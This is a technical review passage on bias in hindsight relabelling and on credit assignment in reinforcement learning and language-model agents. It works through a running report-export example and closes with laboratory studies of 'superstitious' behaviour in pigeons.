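Blier and Ollivier turned this into a theorem about any environment with a finite number of states $S$, each of which can be a goal. They add a "freeze" action that moves the agent to a random state and keeps it there for good, and again assume that the agent sometimes tries every action and visits every state. Any values that HER converges to are then too high for the freeze action, for every goal and from every state in which the agent is not yet frozen.

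The proof starts from the frozen states, which HER values correctly because the agent either stays on its goal forever or never reaches it. The estimated value of freezing therefore depends on how often the action appears to land on the goal. The true frequency is $1/S$, which is also the frequency in copies that keep their original goal. In relabelled copies the action always succeeds, because the goal is wherever the agent landed, so any mixture of the two gives a frequency above $1/S$.

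A small calculation shows how an overrated action can, but need not, become the top-rated one. Suppose clients ask for a report in one of four formats equally often. The dashboard's "quick export" button produces one of the four at random, so it is right 25% of the time. Choosing the format from a menu works 50% of the time, and otherwise the export stalls and produces nothing useful. The agent tries each method 100 times, 25 times per format. HER replays every transition once with its original goal and four times with the goal reached. On average, the entries for the goal "PDF" are as follows.

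| | Quick export | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Tries when the client wanted a PDF | 25 | 25 |
| Successes among those tries | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Runs for any client that produced a PDF | 25 | 12.5 |
| Relabelled copies of those runs, all successes | 100 | 50 |
| Successes out of all entries | 106.25 of 125 | 62.5 of 75 |
| Estimated success rate | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| True success rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Relabelling makes quick export look better than menu export, though it is the worse method. Both estimates are inflated, but quick export's is inflated more, because every export in an unwanted format becomes a success for some other client, while a stalled menu export can't become a success for anyone. More data doesn't help, since ten times as many tries would multiply every count by ten and leave the estimates unchanged.

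With $k$ relabelled copies, a method that reaches its goal with probability $q$ and otherwise produces nothing gets the estimate

$$\hat q = \frac{q(1+k)}{1+kq}.$$

For any $k$ above zero, this equals $q$ only if $q$ is 0 or 1, which is a simple case of the deterministic theorem. The distortion gets worse as the number of possible goals grows. With a hundred formats, quick export would be right 1% of the time, but its estimate would still be 0.80, so it would outrank any menu that worked less than about 45% of the time.

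### Attempts to correct the bias

The simplest way to avoid the bias is to choose the replayed goals without looking at the outcome. If the system replays each of the 100 quick exports under all four formats, 25 of the 100 entries for "PDF" are successes, and the estimate is right. Matthews and colleagues update every transition for every goal, although they do this to extract more information, not to correct for luck. The idea goes back to the early 1990s but usually required too much computation. Matthews and colleagues' network gives the values for all goals at once, so learning about 512 goals is only 34% slower than learning about one. This method requires a fixed list of goals and a way to check each of them, which an office assistant rarely has.

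*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) addresses a different bias. HER treats an action as if the agent had taken it in pursuit of the new goal, but an agent with that goal might well have done something else. To compensate, ARCHER gives larger rewards for relabelled transitions than for real ones. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, this made the agent learn faster, while giving real transitions the larger rewards slowed learning.

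ARCHER doesn't correct for chance, and it makes things worse in the export example. If real rewards count half as much as relabelled ones, as in one of Lanka and Wu's settings, quick export scores 0.825 and the menu 0.75, so the gap grows from under 0.02 to 0.075. Blier and Ollivier's theorem also suggests that the gains on the robot arms came from faster learning rather than more accurate final values, since chance plays little part in such simulations. This fits Lanka and Wu's observation that plain HER eventually caught up in some experiments.

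Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, correct for chance directly. They describe HER's problem as survivorship bias: if an accident can keep a robot from its goal, HER substitutes that goal only in runs where the accident didn't happen. As a result, the robot learns to run red lights. Leaving out some details, they use Bayes' rule to work out how much relabelling distorts the next states:

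$$P(s' \mid s,a,g') = P(s' \mid s,a)\cdot\frac{P(g' \mid s')}{P(g' \mid s,a)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that HER picks $g'$ once the next state is known, divided by the probability before it is known. For quick export and "PDF", it is 1 divided by 0.25, so the relabelled copies always show a PDF, which is four times too often.

USHER corrects this by weighting each outcome by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the replayed data, so overrepresented outcomes count for less. In the export example, successes make up 85% of the replayed entries for quick export but only 25% of real tries, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29. Failures make up 15% of entries and 75% of real tries, so each gets a weight of 5. The weighted estimate for quick export is then 0.25, and the same calculation for the menu gives 0.50.

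In practice, the system has to learn these frequencies from data, and large weights on rare failures make learning noisy. Schramm and colleagues therefore keep the weights within limits, which brings back some of the bias. With the limits that worked best for them, roughly 0.77 and 1.3, quick export would still lead in the example by 0.77 to 0.75. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It similarly accepts a small bias in exchange for much less noise, by applying only a partial correction to relabelled runs.

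Despite the cap, USHER did better than HER on tasks where chance mattered. In one simulation, a robot threw a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind. The robot succeeded about 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. On tasks without chance, the two performed about equally well.

### Imitating good outcomes also imitates luck

The same problem arises without relabelling if a system learns only from runs that turned out well. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies models that learn to predict which action usually preceded a given result. An operator asks for a high reward, and the model takes the actions that preceded high rewards in its training data.

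In their example, an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or choose between two gambles. One gamble gives a reward of 1 half the time, but its average reward is $-2.5$. If the data contain each choice equally often, a third of the runs that earned exactly 1 come from this gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and earns $-2.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx -0.17$ on average. No amount of data fixes this, because selecting runs by their reward removes the ones in which the gamble lost.

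Paster and colleagues proved that a model trained by this kind of imitation can reliably reach a result if and only if knowing the result wouldn't change the probabilities of how the environment responds to the actions. This is close to the condition behind Blier and Ollivier's proof. In both cases, selecting by outcome is harmless if the outcome reveals nothing about luck. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups runs by what the agent did, so that a run's group doesn't reveal how chance events turned out. It then labels each run with its group's average reward. In the gambling example, winning and losing gambles would get the same poor average.

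Ignoring failed episodes doesn't avoid this problem, which matters for agent memory because some systems, such as Agent Workflow Memory, keep only successful runs. In the export example, such a memory would hold 25 quick exports and 50 menu exports. An agent that chose each method in proportion to these counts would succeed about 42% of the time, compared with 50% if it always used the menu.

### Leaving out how the run ended

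A related bias appears when a system learns only from the part of a run before it failed. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found this bias in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains large networks to judge which goals an action leads to. If a robot falls over, the method relabels only the states before the fall and gives them the same total weight as the states from a long, stable run.

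The correct weight for a run that lasts $L$ more steps is $1-\gamma^{L}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 0.10 for a run that ends in a fall after 10 more steps and 0.99 for one that lasts 500 more. Giving both a weight of 1 makes the short run count about ten times too much. Li and colleagues proved that the method overestimates how well actions reach their goals, and saw robots rush to a goal and then fall over or hit a wall. With the correct weight, robots stayed at the goal at least as long on all twelve tasks, and much longer on nine.

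Saving the good part of a failed episode carries the same risk. Suppose an agent speeds up the export by opening twenty sessions at once. The file arrives, but a minute later the dashboard locks the account. The lesson from the steps up to the export would be to open twenty sessions, with no mention of the lockout. That lesson isn't a superstition, because the extra sessions did speed up the export, but it is still bad advice.

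### What carries over to written lessons

The theorems concern systems that average over many transitions, which a language model writing a lesson does not do. The figure of 0.85 therefore can't be used to estimate how confident such a model would be in quick export. The effect of selection still applies. If the system picks the goal after seeing the result, the run counts as a success whether the method is reliable or random.

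A language model also has an advantage over HER because it can reason about chance. If it reads on the help page that quick export picks a format at random, it can write "use the menu if the format matters" without any statistics, while HER has no way to use such text.

But often the trajectory shows only that the agent clicked a button and got a CSV file. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the button picks one of four formats at random on each click or that it always gives the same format, which could equally be any of the four. The first click gives a CSV file with probability 1/4 in either case, so the odds stay even. One run therefore gives no evidence about whether the button is reliable, and relabelling the run as a successful CSV export doesn't add any. If a second, independent click also gives a CSV file, the probability that the button always does so rises to 80%.

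Corrections like USHER's can't be applied here, because a single episode provides no frequencies to correct. Running the method again on the new goal, as BREW does, is more useful. Kirtania and colleagues value the second run for the variety it brings, but it also tests whether the first success was luck, because the system now sets the goal before the outcome is known. If the agent attempted the relabelled CSV task with quick export, it would fail three times out of four.

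### Hidden state and changing conditions

Paster and colleagues point out that a deterministic system can look random to an agent that can't see all of it. The deterministic theorem may therefore not cover most office tasks, even though few of them involve anything like a die roll. Suppose quick export uses whatever format the last user chose. The agent doesn't know who used the dashboard last, so the result is random from its point of view, and relabelling will overrate the button as before.

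Hidden causes can also make repeated tries misleading. If nobody else uses the dashboard that morning, ten quick exports in a row will all give a CSV file. The calculation that reached 80% after two clicks assumed independent tries, but these ten share one hidden cause, so they give little more evidence than a single try. USHER has a similar limit. Its proof assumes that the agent sees everything that affects what happens next, but in the ball-throwing simulation the wind was set at the start of each episode and stayed constant. USHER still beat HER there, though its value estimates were inaccurate.

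Conditions can also change between episodes, which they never did in ECHO's gridworld. On a live website, a redesign can break a procedure that had always worked, and outcome frequencies recorded before the redesign no longer apply. A language model can at least record the circumstances, for example "CSV on 3 March, after a colleague had exported a CSV". If the same button later produces a PDF, that note gives the agent a clue to the hidden cause, which "quick export produces CSV files" would not.

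## Theory of deciding which step caused an outcome

Relabelling determines which goal a run counts towards, but not which steps caused the result. In reinforcement learning, working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to a later outcome is called temporal credit assignment. Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961, and in 1988 Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, a method that much later work builds on. Much of the theory since then is about estimating a quantity like $\Delta$, the difference a step makes to the chance of success.

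### Temporal-difference learning and recency

Temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the reward to expect from each state. After every step, it compares the old estimate with the reward received plus the estimate for the new state:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The TD error $\delta_t$ is positive if the step went better than expected. The simplest version of TD learning corrects only the value of the state the agent has just left, so a reward takes many episodes to affect the value of the first step. Eligibility traces speed this up. Each action gets a trace of 1, which shrinks by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ at every later step, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Each TD error then corrects the values of all earlier actions in proportion to their traces.

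Suppose an agent logs in, clears the cache and exports a report, and gets a reward of 1 for a complete export. All values start at zero, with a discount factor $\gamma = 1$, a trace decay $\lambda = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The export's value rises by 0.1, the cache step's by 0.09 and the login's by 0.081. Clearing the cache did nothing for the export, but it gets more credit than the necessary login just because it came later. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) objects that such methods use time as their only measure of relevance.

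This early mistake doesn't have to last. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley and Machado, 2024) proves that methods that give more credit to recent steps still converge to the correct values, and gives an example where methods that break this rule diverge. So recency is a reasonable starting guess if later experience can correct it.

An agent can discover that a step is useless by sometimes skipping it. Suppose exports succeed 80% of the time, whether or not the agent clears the cache first. If the agent sometimes clears the cache and sometimes exports directly, its value estimates for both choices settle at 0.8. If it always clears the cache, the estimate for clearing settles at 0.8 while the estimate for exporting directly stays at its initial value of zero. Clearing the cache then appears to be worth 0.8 more than exporting directly, until the agent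 tries exporting directly.

### Advantage

Even with varied experience, clearing the cache has a value of 0.8. That isn't its credit, because the agent already had an 80% chance of success when it logged in. The advantage of an action removes what the agent could expect anyway:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average value of the actions the agent might take in that state, weighted by how often it takes them. Clearing the cache has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

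Advantage compares a step with what the agent usually does, so it can mislead when used to choose the steps of a written procedure. If the agent takes a step with probability $p$, the step's advantage is $(1-p)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in expected outcome between taking the step and skipping it. Logging in has a $\Delta$ of 0.8, since nothing exports without it. Its advantage is 0.4 for an agent that logs in half the time, 0.008 for one that logs in 99% of the time, and zero for one that always does. This is harmless when training a model's weights, because a good step that the agent always takes needs no reinforcement. But if a memory system deleted every step with zero advantage, it would delete the login step for an agent that always logs in.

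Methods that credit steps by changes in a forecast have the same property. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes RUDDER as training a model to predict the final reward from a partial run, then crediting each step with the change in that prediction. Among newer methods for language-model agents, SPA-RL similarly uses a small network's estimate of progress, and IGPO uses the change in the log probability of success. If every run includes a login, the forecast is 80% both before and after it, so the login gets no credit.

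A forecast of success can also change after a step that had no effect on the outcome. If a strong model always clears the cache and a weak one never does, a predictor that sees only their actions will learn to associate clearing the cache with success, but only because the strong model is the one that does it. Teaching the weak model to clear the cache wouldn't help.

### Hindsight credit assignment

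Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome instead of predicting it. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $h(a \mid s,y)$ how often it had taken that action among runs that later reached state $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a \mid s,y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(y \mid s,a)}{P(y \mid s)}.$$

The ratio is above 1 if the action makes $y$ more likely, below 1 if it makes $y$ less likely, and exactly 1 if it is irrelevant. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that the advantage can be written with this ratio:

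$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^{\pi}(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge1}\left(\frac{h(a \mid s,X_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)}-1\right)\gamma^k R_k\right].$$

The first two terms compare the action's immediate reward with the usual one. The sum weights each later reward $R_k$ by how much more or less likely the action made the state $X_k$ in which it occurred.

If the agent clears the cache in 50 of 100 runs, about 80 exports succeed, 40 with the step and 40 without. The step appears in half of the successful runs and half of all runs, so its ratio is 1 and its credit is zero. If an agent logs in on half its runs, every completed export follows a login, so the login's ratio is 2. Since 40% of that agent's runs succeed, the login's credit is (2 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.4, as before. The time between the login and the export does not affect the credit.

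The method looks back from the result, as relabelling does, but it avoids relabelling's bias because failures still count in the denominator. If the agent uses the random "quick export" button and the menu equally often, the ratio for producing the wanted format is 2/3 for the button and 4/3 for the menu, which correctly ranks the menu higher.

According to *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), hindsight credit assignment doesn't update actions that have no effect. But an action can affect the final state without affecting the reward. Suppose $y$ describes the whole browser, including its cache. In every run that ends with a complete export and an empty cache, the agent cleared the cache, so the ratio is 2 and this idle step looks as important as logging in. In runs that end with a complete export and a full cache, the ratio is 0, and clearing the cache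 looks like an obstacle. The two errors cancel over many runs, but the credit from any single successful run is wrong.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, proved a general version of this. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the 2019 method (in a slightly simplified form) reduces to REINFORCE, which credits each action with all the reward that follows. They replace the future state with a description $u$ of the rewarding outcome and define the contribution of an action as

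$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

The estimates are right on average if $u$ is "fully predictive" of the reward, meaning that once $u$ is known, the earlier state and action add no information about the reward. Further detail in $u$ tends to add noise. In the report example, a good $u$ would include the file's format and leave out the cache's state. A language model looking for what led to a result also has to choose which details to include, usually implicitly, when it describes the result.

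### Skill and luck

Conditioning on an outcome doesn't show whether it was due to luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who is learning football. She plays badly in a game, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is strong. A simple learning method would reinforce everything Alice did. Alice couldn't have known Megan's strength beforehand, but she can take it into account afterwards because nothing she did caused it.

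The method uses the rest of the run to build a summary $\Phi$ of such outside influences. It then credits an action with $G - V(s,\Phi)$, the total reward minus the reward expected from that state under the same influences. Suppose all failed exports happen because the server is overloaded. If $\Phi$ leaves out the server's condition, the expected reward is 0.8, so every action gets credit of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in a successful run and −0.8 in a failed one. The credit for clearing the cache then averages to zero only over many runs. If $\Phi$ includes the server's condition, the expected reward is 1 when the server is working normally and 0 when it is overloaded. Clearing the cache then gets zero credit in each run, as an agent writing a lesson from one episode would need.

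The summary $\Phi$ must be independent of the action, given the state in which the agent took it. If the agent itself overloaded the server by opening twenty sessions, treating the overload as bad luck would excuse the action that caused it. At the extreme, a summary that reveals the action can lead the agent to treat every outcome as chance, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness. In a test where the reward contained very little noise, their agent lost some performance because its summary wasn't perfectly independent of the action.

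The counterfactual method did well when luck had a large effect on the total reward. In one task, the agent could pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next, and open a door for a small reward if it had the key. Each apple was worth 1 or 10, at random from episode to episode, so the total reward was weak evidence of whether taking the key had been a good idea. A standard method needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. The counterfactual method learned the task quickly and consistently, and did better than both versions of the 2019 method.

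*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests the distinction more directly. In its test task, the first of 100 actions leads to either a "skill" branch, where the last action decides the reward, or a "luck" branch, where a coin flip near the start decides it. An action late in the luck branch should get no credit, even if the coin flip went well. The 2019 method fails because both branches end with the same observation, so the outcome it conditions on doesn't show which branch was taken. When noise was heavy, the new method beat all the others because it compares runs with the same noise, which cancels out.

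The Shapley value can give credit to steps that substitute for each other. Suppose the agent sets PDF as the default format and also selects PDF when exporting, although either step would be enough. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a $\Delta$ of zero while the other is present, but removing both makes the task fail. *MemCredit* (2026) raises the same problem for memory entries that contain the same necessary fact. A Shapley value averages a step's effect over all possible orders of adding the steps. If having at least one of the two raises the success rate from 0 to 0.8, each gets 0.4, while an irrelevant step such as clearing the cache gets zero.

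### Credit for the export and credit for the task

In the report example, suppose the agent clears the cache in half its runs and independently chooses CSV in half. CSV exports complete 90% of the time and PDF exports 70%, which gives the overall 80%. The client accepts only a PDF, and sending always works.

| Step | Export completes, with and without the step | Difference | Task succeeds, with and without the step | Difference |
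|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | 80%, 0% | +80 points | 35%, 0% | +35 points |
| Clear the cache | 80%, 80% | 0 | 35%, 35% | 0 |
| Choose CSV rather than PDF | 90%, 70% | +20 points | 0%, 70% | −70 points |

Clearing the cache helps neither the export nor the task. Choosing CSV makes the export more reliable but the task impossible. A system that credited steps with the export's success would therefore store the choice that made the episode fail, because it would be treating success at the substep as progress towards the goal.

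Sometimes that treatment is correct. If a step affects the task only through whether the substep succeeds, then

$$\Delta_{\text{task}} = \Delta_{\text{substep}} \times \left[P(\text{task} \mid \text{substep succeeds}) - P(\text{task} \mid \text{substep fails})\right].$$

Logging in fits this. Of the completed exports, 35/80, or 43.75%, lead to a successful task, and no failed export does. The formula gives 0.80 × 0.4375 = 0.35, as in the table. For CSV, it gives 0.20 × 0.4375, a gain of almost 9 points, but the true effect is a loss of 70 points. The formula fails because CSV also affects the task through the file's format, which "export completed" doesn't capture.

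If the substep's aim is instead "export completed as a PDF", choosing CSV lowers the chance of reaching it from 70% to zero. Every PDF export leads to a successful task, so the formula correctly gives −0.70 × 1 = −0.70. This aim meets Meulemans and colleagues' requirement that an outcome's description include everything the later reward depends on.

A substep is separable enough to reuse when the rest of the task depends on it only through its stated aim. A login usually qualifies, because the dashboard behaves the same however the agent logged in. Opening twenty sessions to speed up an export doesn't qualify, because it locked the account, a side effect outside the aim. The new task must also start from the conditions the procedure assumes and need the same result. An accountant who wants a CSV needs a different result. Even when these conditions hold, separability justifies reusing the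 substep as a whole but doesn't justify keeping every step in it.

### Step-level credit for language-model agents

Many systems that train language-model agents still start from one score per episode. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts a task several times, and every action in an attempt gets that attempt's reward minus the group's average. If half the attempts succeed, each action in a successful one gets +0.5, whether the action was choosing the format or clearing the cache. Zhang cites an "echo trap" that another group observed under such training, in which agents settled into calling the same tool repeatedly with the same inputs.

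*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) adds a comparison between actions taken from the same state. Its method, GiGPO, searches a group of attempts for states that occur more than once, such as the same page of search results, and calls them anchor states. It then compares the later outcomes of the different actions that the agent took there. In an example from a simulated shop, clicking the first item came out ahead of clicking the second, which came out ahead of going to the next page. In the notation of *State2State* (2026), a later paper that also trains agents with GiGPO, an action's total advantage is

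$$A(a_t) = A^{E}(\tau) + \omega A^{S}(a_t),$$

where $A^E$ is the score of the whole episode, $A^S$ is the comparison within the anchor state, and $\omega$ sets how much the comparison counts.

This is close to the comparison needed to judge the cache step. If some attempts clear the cache from the logged-in page and others don't, their success rates should be about equal. But groups are small. With four attempts of each kind and a 35% chance of success, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points from luck alone. Training averages over thousands of such groups, whereas a written lesson based on one group would keep its error. The step-level term also can't cancel the +0.5 that an idle step gets from the episode-level term in a single successful run.

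States that look the same can also differ in ways the agent can't see, and Zhang shows how badly this can mislead anyone working from logs. In the cache example, the same problem arises if the dashboard is slow on half of all days, the log doesn't record its speed, and the agent clears the cache on exactly the slow days. Every run succeeds. If slow exports would fail without clearing, and clearing makes no difference on fast days, then clearing raises the success rate by 50 points on average. If slow exports would work anyway, but clearing on a fast day would log the agent out, then clearing lowers the success rate by 50 points on average. The logs are identical in both cases, so no method can determine from them alone whether clearing helps or harms.

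Zhang also proves that a step's effect can be estimated without bias if an evaluator restores the same state, including the hidden parts, and tries both actions under the same conditions afterwards. The estimate is the average difference in outcome. For an agent, this requires restoring the website or file system, not just copying the text of the log back into the model. When restoring isn't possible, some methods use a model to predict what would have happened otherwise. HCAPO uses the whole run to generate other continuations for each turn, while C3 substitutes a default turn and uses a model to estimate how the run would have gone. Zhang classes both as estimates relative to the model unless someone checks them against real reruns. They can still be useful because a language model has learned what caches do, but a model that associates clearing caches with success will probably predict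 failure without that step.

Of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in full, only 10 propose a mechanism that explicitly addresses information hidden from the agent. Most methods in this literature are therefore poorly equipped to rule out the slow dashboard example.

### Asking a model which step went wrong

Memory systems for agents usually simply have a model read the log and name the cause. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, a model works backwards through the agent's reasoning after a failure to find the immediate cause, the recent decisions that made it possible, the root cause, and any contributing factors. If a checkout fails, the immediate cause might be a missing payment method and the root cause an earlier decision not to check the requirements. After a success, the model looks for the strategies that worked and for wasted effort.

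The system can also divide a run into subtasks, such as logging in, retrieving data and processing it, and write two to four tips for each. This is a sensible response to the problem of separability, since a login tip from a music app may help with a payment app. But when tips conflict, the system prefers those from successful runs. If a run succeeded by luck and produced a tip to clear the cache, that tip would override a correct tip to skip this step from a run that failed for another reason.

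On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated everyday apps, the agent with subtask tips completed 73.2% of unseen tasks, compared with 69.6% without memory. It completed every variant of a task in 64.3% of scenarios, up from 50.0% without memory, and in 10 of the 21 hardest scenarios, up from 4. With the simpler of two retrieval methods, subtask tips led to slightly more completed tasks than tips about whole runs (73.8% against 72.0%), but fewer scenarios in which the agent completed every variant (57.1% against 62.5%).

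Memory also lowered success on easy tasks to 94.4%, a loss of about two tasks in 36. The agent had previously solved these tasks every time, and some of the tips came from them. The experiments compare kinds of tips and ways of retrieving them, but do not compare tips written with and without the causal analysis. They show that the system as a whole helps, but not how often the model identified the right cause.

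Other work directly measures how accurately methods identify the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, in which people marked the earliest decisive mistake. The best prompting method it tested found the right step in about a quarter of the shorter logs, and none found it in as many as a tenth of the longer, hand-crafted ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with much stronger models. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with smaller or older models.

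| Model and method | Right step, shorter logs | Right step, longer logs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | 20.6% | 13.8% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reading step by step | 10.6% | 16.1% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
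| Opus 5, prompted | 50.8% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |

The shorter logs average 9 steps and the longer ones 29, so random guessing would be right at least 11% and 3% of the time. The strong models do far better than that, and better than the models of 2025, but they still miss the marked step in about half of the shorter logs and more than 60% of the longer ones. The two groups tested on different subsets, and the second group's percentages for longer logs fit a sample of only 28, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 is a single log. Newer models may well score higher. The marked answers are human judgements about which step was decisive, and experts can disagree.

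Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues identify one reason for the errors, which they call downstream contamination. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying to recover. Those later steps look worse than the click that caused them, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick a step that is too late. This resembles the recency error in TD learning, except that here a judge assigns blame instead of credit. In the report example, the judge might blame the email, because the client received the wrong file at that step.

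The SOAP method first scores how unusual each step looks in a model's internal representations. It then passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps it seems to depend on, judging by the model's attention. With SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B was about as accurate as much larger models that simply read the log. On a harder set of runs by a web and file agent, however, SOAP found 23.2% of the decisive steps, fewer than the 28.3% that another method found with GPT-4o.

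Zheng and colleagues suggest that models may contain more information about the faulty step than their answers reveal. Qwen2.5-7B identified the faulty step in 12.7% of the shorter logs when asked directly, but a simple classifier reading its internal activations found it in 47.6%. Some of the gap comes from the classifier's training on examples with the faulty step marked, which the prompted model hadn't received. Adjusting the model's internal signals while it answered raised its own accuracy to 30.2%, which is better evidence that the model already contained some of the information.

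These benchmarks also score only one decisive mistake in each failed run, which in the report episode is the choice of CSV. They don't test whether a judge can recognise a step that didn't affect the outcome, such as clearing the cache.

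## Laboratory studies of accidental reinforcement in animals and people

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how animals and people come to repeat actions that have no effect. The experiments often deliver rewards on a timer, whatever the subject does. Every action then has a $\Delta$ of zero, so any ritual the subject develops around the reward is useless.

### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner (1948), in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, kept eight pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock moved a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their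 heads like pendulums. Skinner had not seen these habits to any noticeable degree before the timed feeding began.

Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. Reinforcement means that a reward makes the behaviour before it more frequent. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning at the next feeding too. In a simplified model, a bird divides its time among four acts in proportion to their weights. Each weight starts at one, and each feeding adds one to the weight of the act in progress. The first feeding raises that act's share of the bird's time from 25% to 40%, and a second feeding during the same act raises it to 50%. Early coincidences largely determine which act becomes most frequent, so different birds should develop different rituals.

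Such a ritual can continue long after the rewards stop. After Skinner stopped the timed feedings, one bird made its sideways hop more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. The hop returned when the feedings resumed. After Skinner stopped and restarted the food once more, the bird walked around the cage instead and never hopped again.

Skinner's evidence was thin, though. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, point out that his paper contains measurements for only one bird and otherwise relies on description. Skinner also compared the birds' behavior only with their own behavior before timed feeding began. That comparison shows that the food mattered, but not that it mattered which act the food happened to follow. Regular feeding alone might have triggered the rituals.

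### Two closer looks at the birds

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, fed four pigeons regardless of what they did and recorded 16 kinds of behaviour second by second. Just after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings or did other things that varied from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, they behaved much more alike, and when food came every 12 seconds, all four ended up pecking at the wall that held the hopper.

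The way the pecking began is a serious problem for Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening. This act coincided with food more often than any other, so on his account it should have become their ritual. But it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it, in one case between the seventh and eighth sessions, although that bird hadn't pecked in any earlier session. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that pecking is a pigeon's natural response to food, and that the birds had begun to peck in anticipation, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated before they were fed. They accepted that this didn't explain every case.

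*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) tested the accidental account more directly. Results from five of its experiments can be compared with the account's predictions. Each experiment used four birds and delivered food on a 15-second timer, except where shown.

| What the experimenters did | Prediction if accidental pairing drives the ritual | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
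| Gave free food from the start | Each bird develops its own ritual | All four behaved almost identically, mostly bobbing, stepping and bumping along the hopper wall |
| Rewarded turning or pecking for three days, then gave free food | The trained act continues, because it often coincides with food | The trained act faded and the wall behaviour replaced it |
| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then restarted it | A different ritual may develop | The old pattern returned |
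| Gave food as soon as a bird had stayed by the hopper for three seconds | Wall behaviour increases | No consistent increase |
| Withheld food if a bird stayed by the hopper | Wall behaviour doesn't develop | All four developed it at first; one kept it up and three reduced it |

The last experiment is the most informative because the birds still got food, but not for standing by the hopper, and they went there anyway. Three of them later went there less, which shows that consequences had some influence. When Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked in circles with their heads down, as pigeons do when they look for scattered grain. They concluded that regular feeding elicits parts of the species' ordinary foraging behaviour. Comparisons between species support this. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, chickens on such schedules almost exclusively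 scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when foraging.

### What remains of Skinner's explanation

Skinner's observation that free food produces persistent, useless behaviour has held up. He also maintained that the form of this behaviour was unpredictable, writing in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had often repeated the demonstration and that it produced "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography". Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, questioned whether the later pigeon studies were true replications, since they concentrated on settled behaviour.

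This objection has some force. Staddon and Simmelhag's birds were much less predictable in their first three sessions than later. Timberlake and Lucas agree that their birds had recognisable individual styles, and their category of "wall-directed" behaviour is broad enough to include several of Skinner's rituals. But the wall behaviour appeared within the first two sessions, which left little time for accidental reinforcement to create it.

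Accidental pairing may be better at maintaining an act than at creating one. Neuringer (1970), in *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, found that pigeons whose first three pecks at a key brought food kept pecking when food no longer depended on it, and a 1989 study repeated the result. However, Ingvarsson and Fernandez note that some of these experiments, including Neuringer's, used lights that could have prompted the pecking by themselves, because pigeons peck at a light that regularly comes on before food. In many similar experiments, pecking declined after food stopped depending on it, often almost to nothing.

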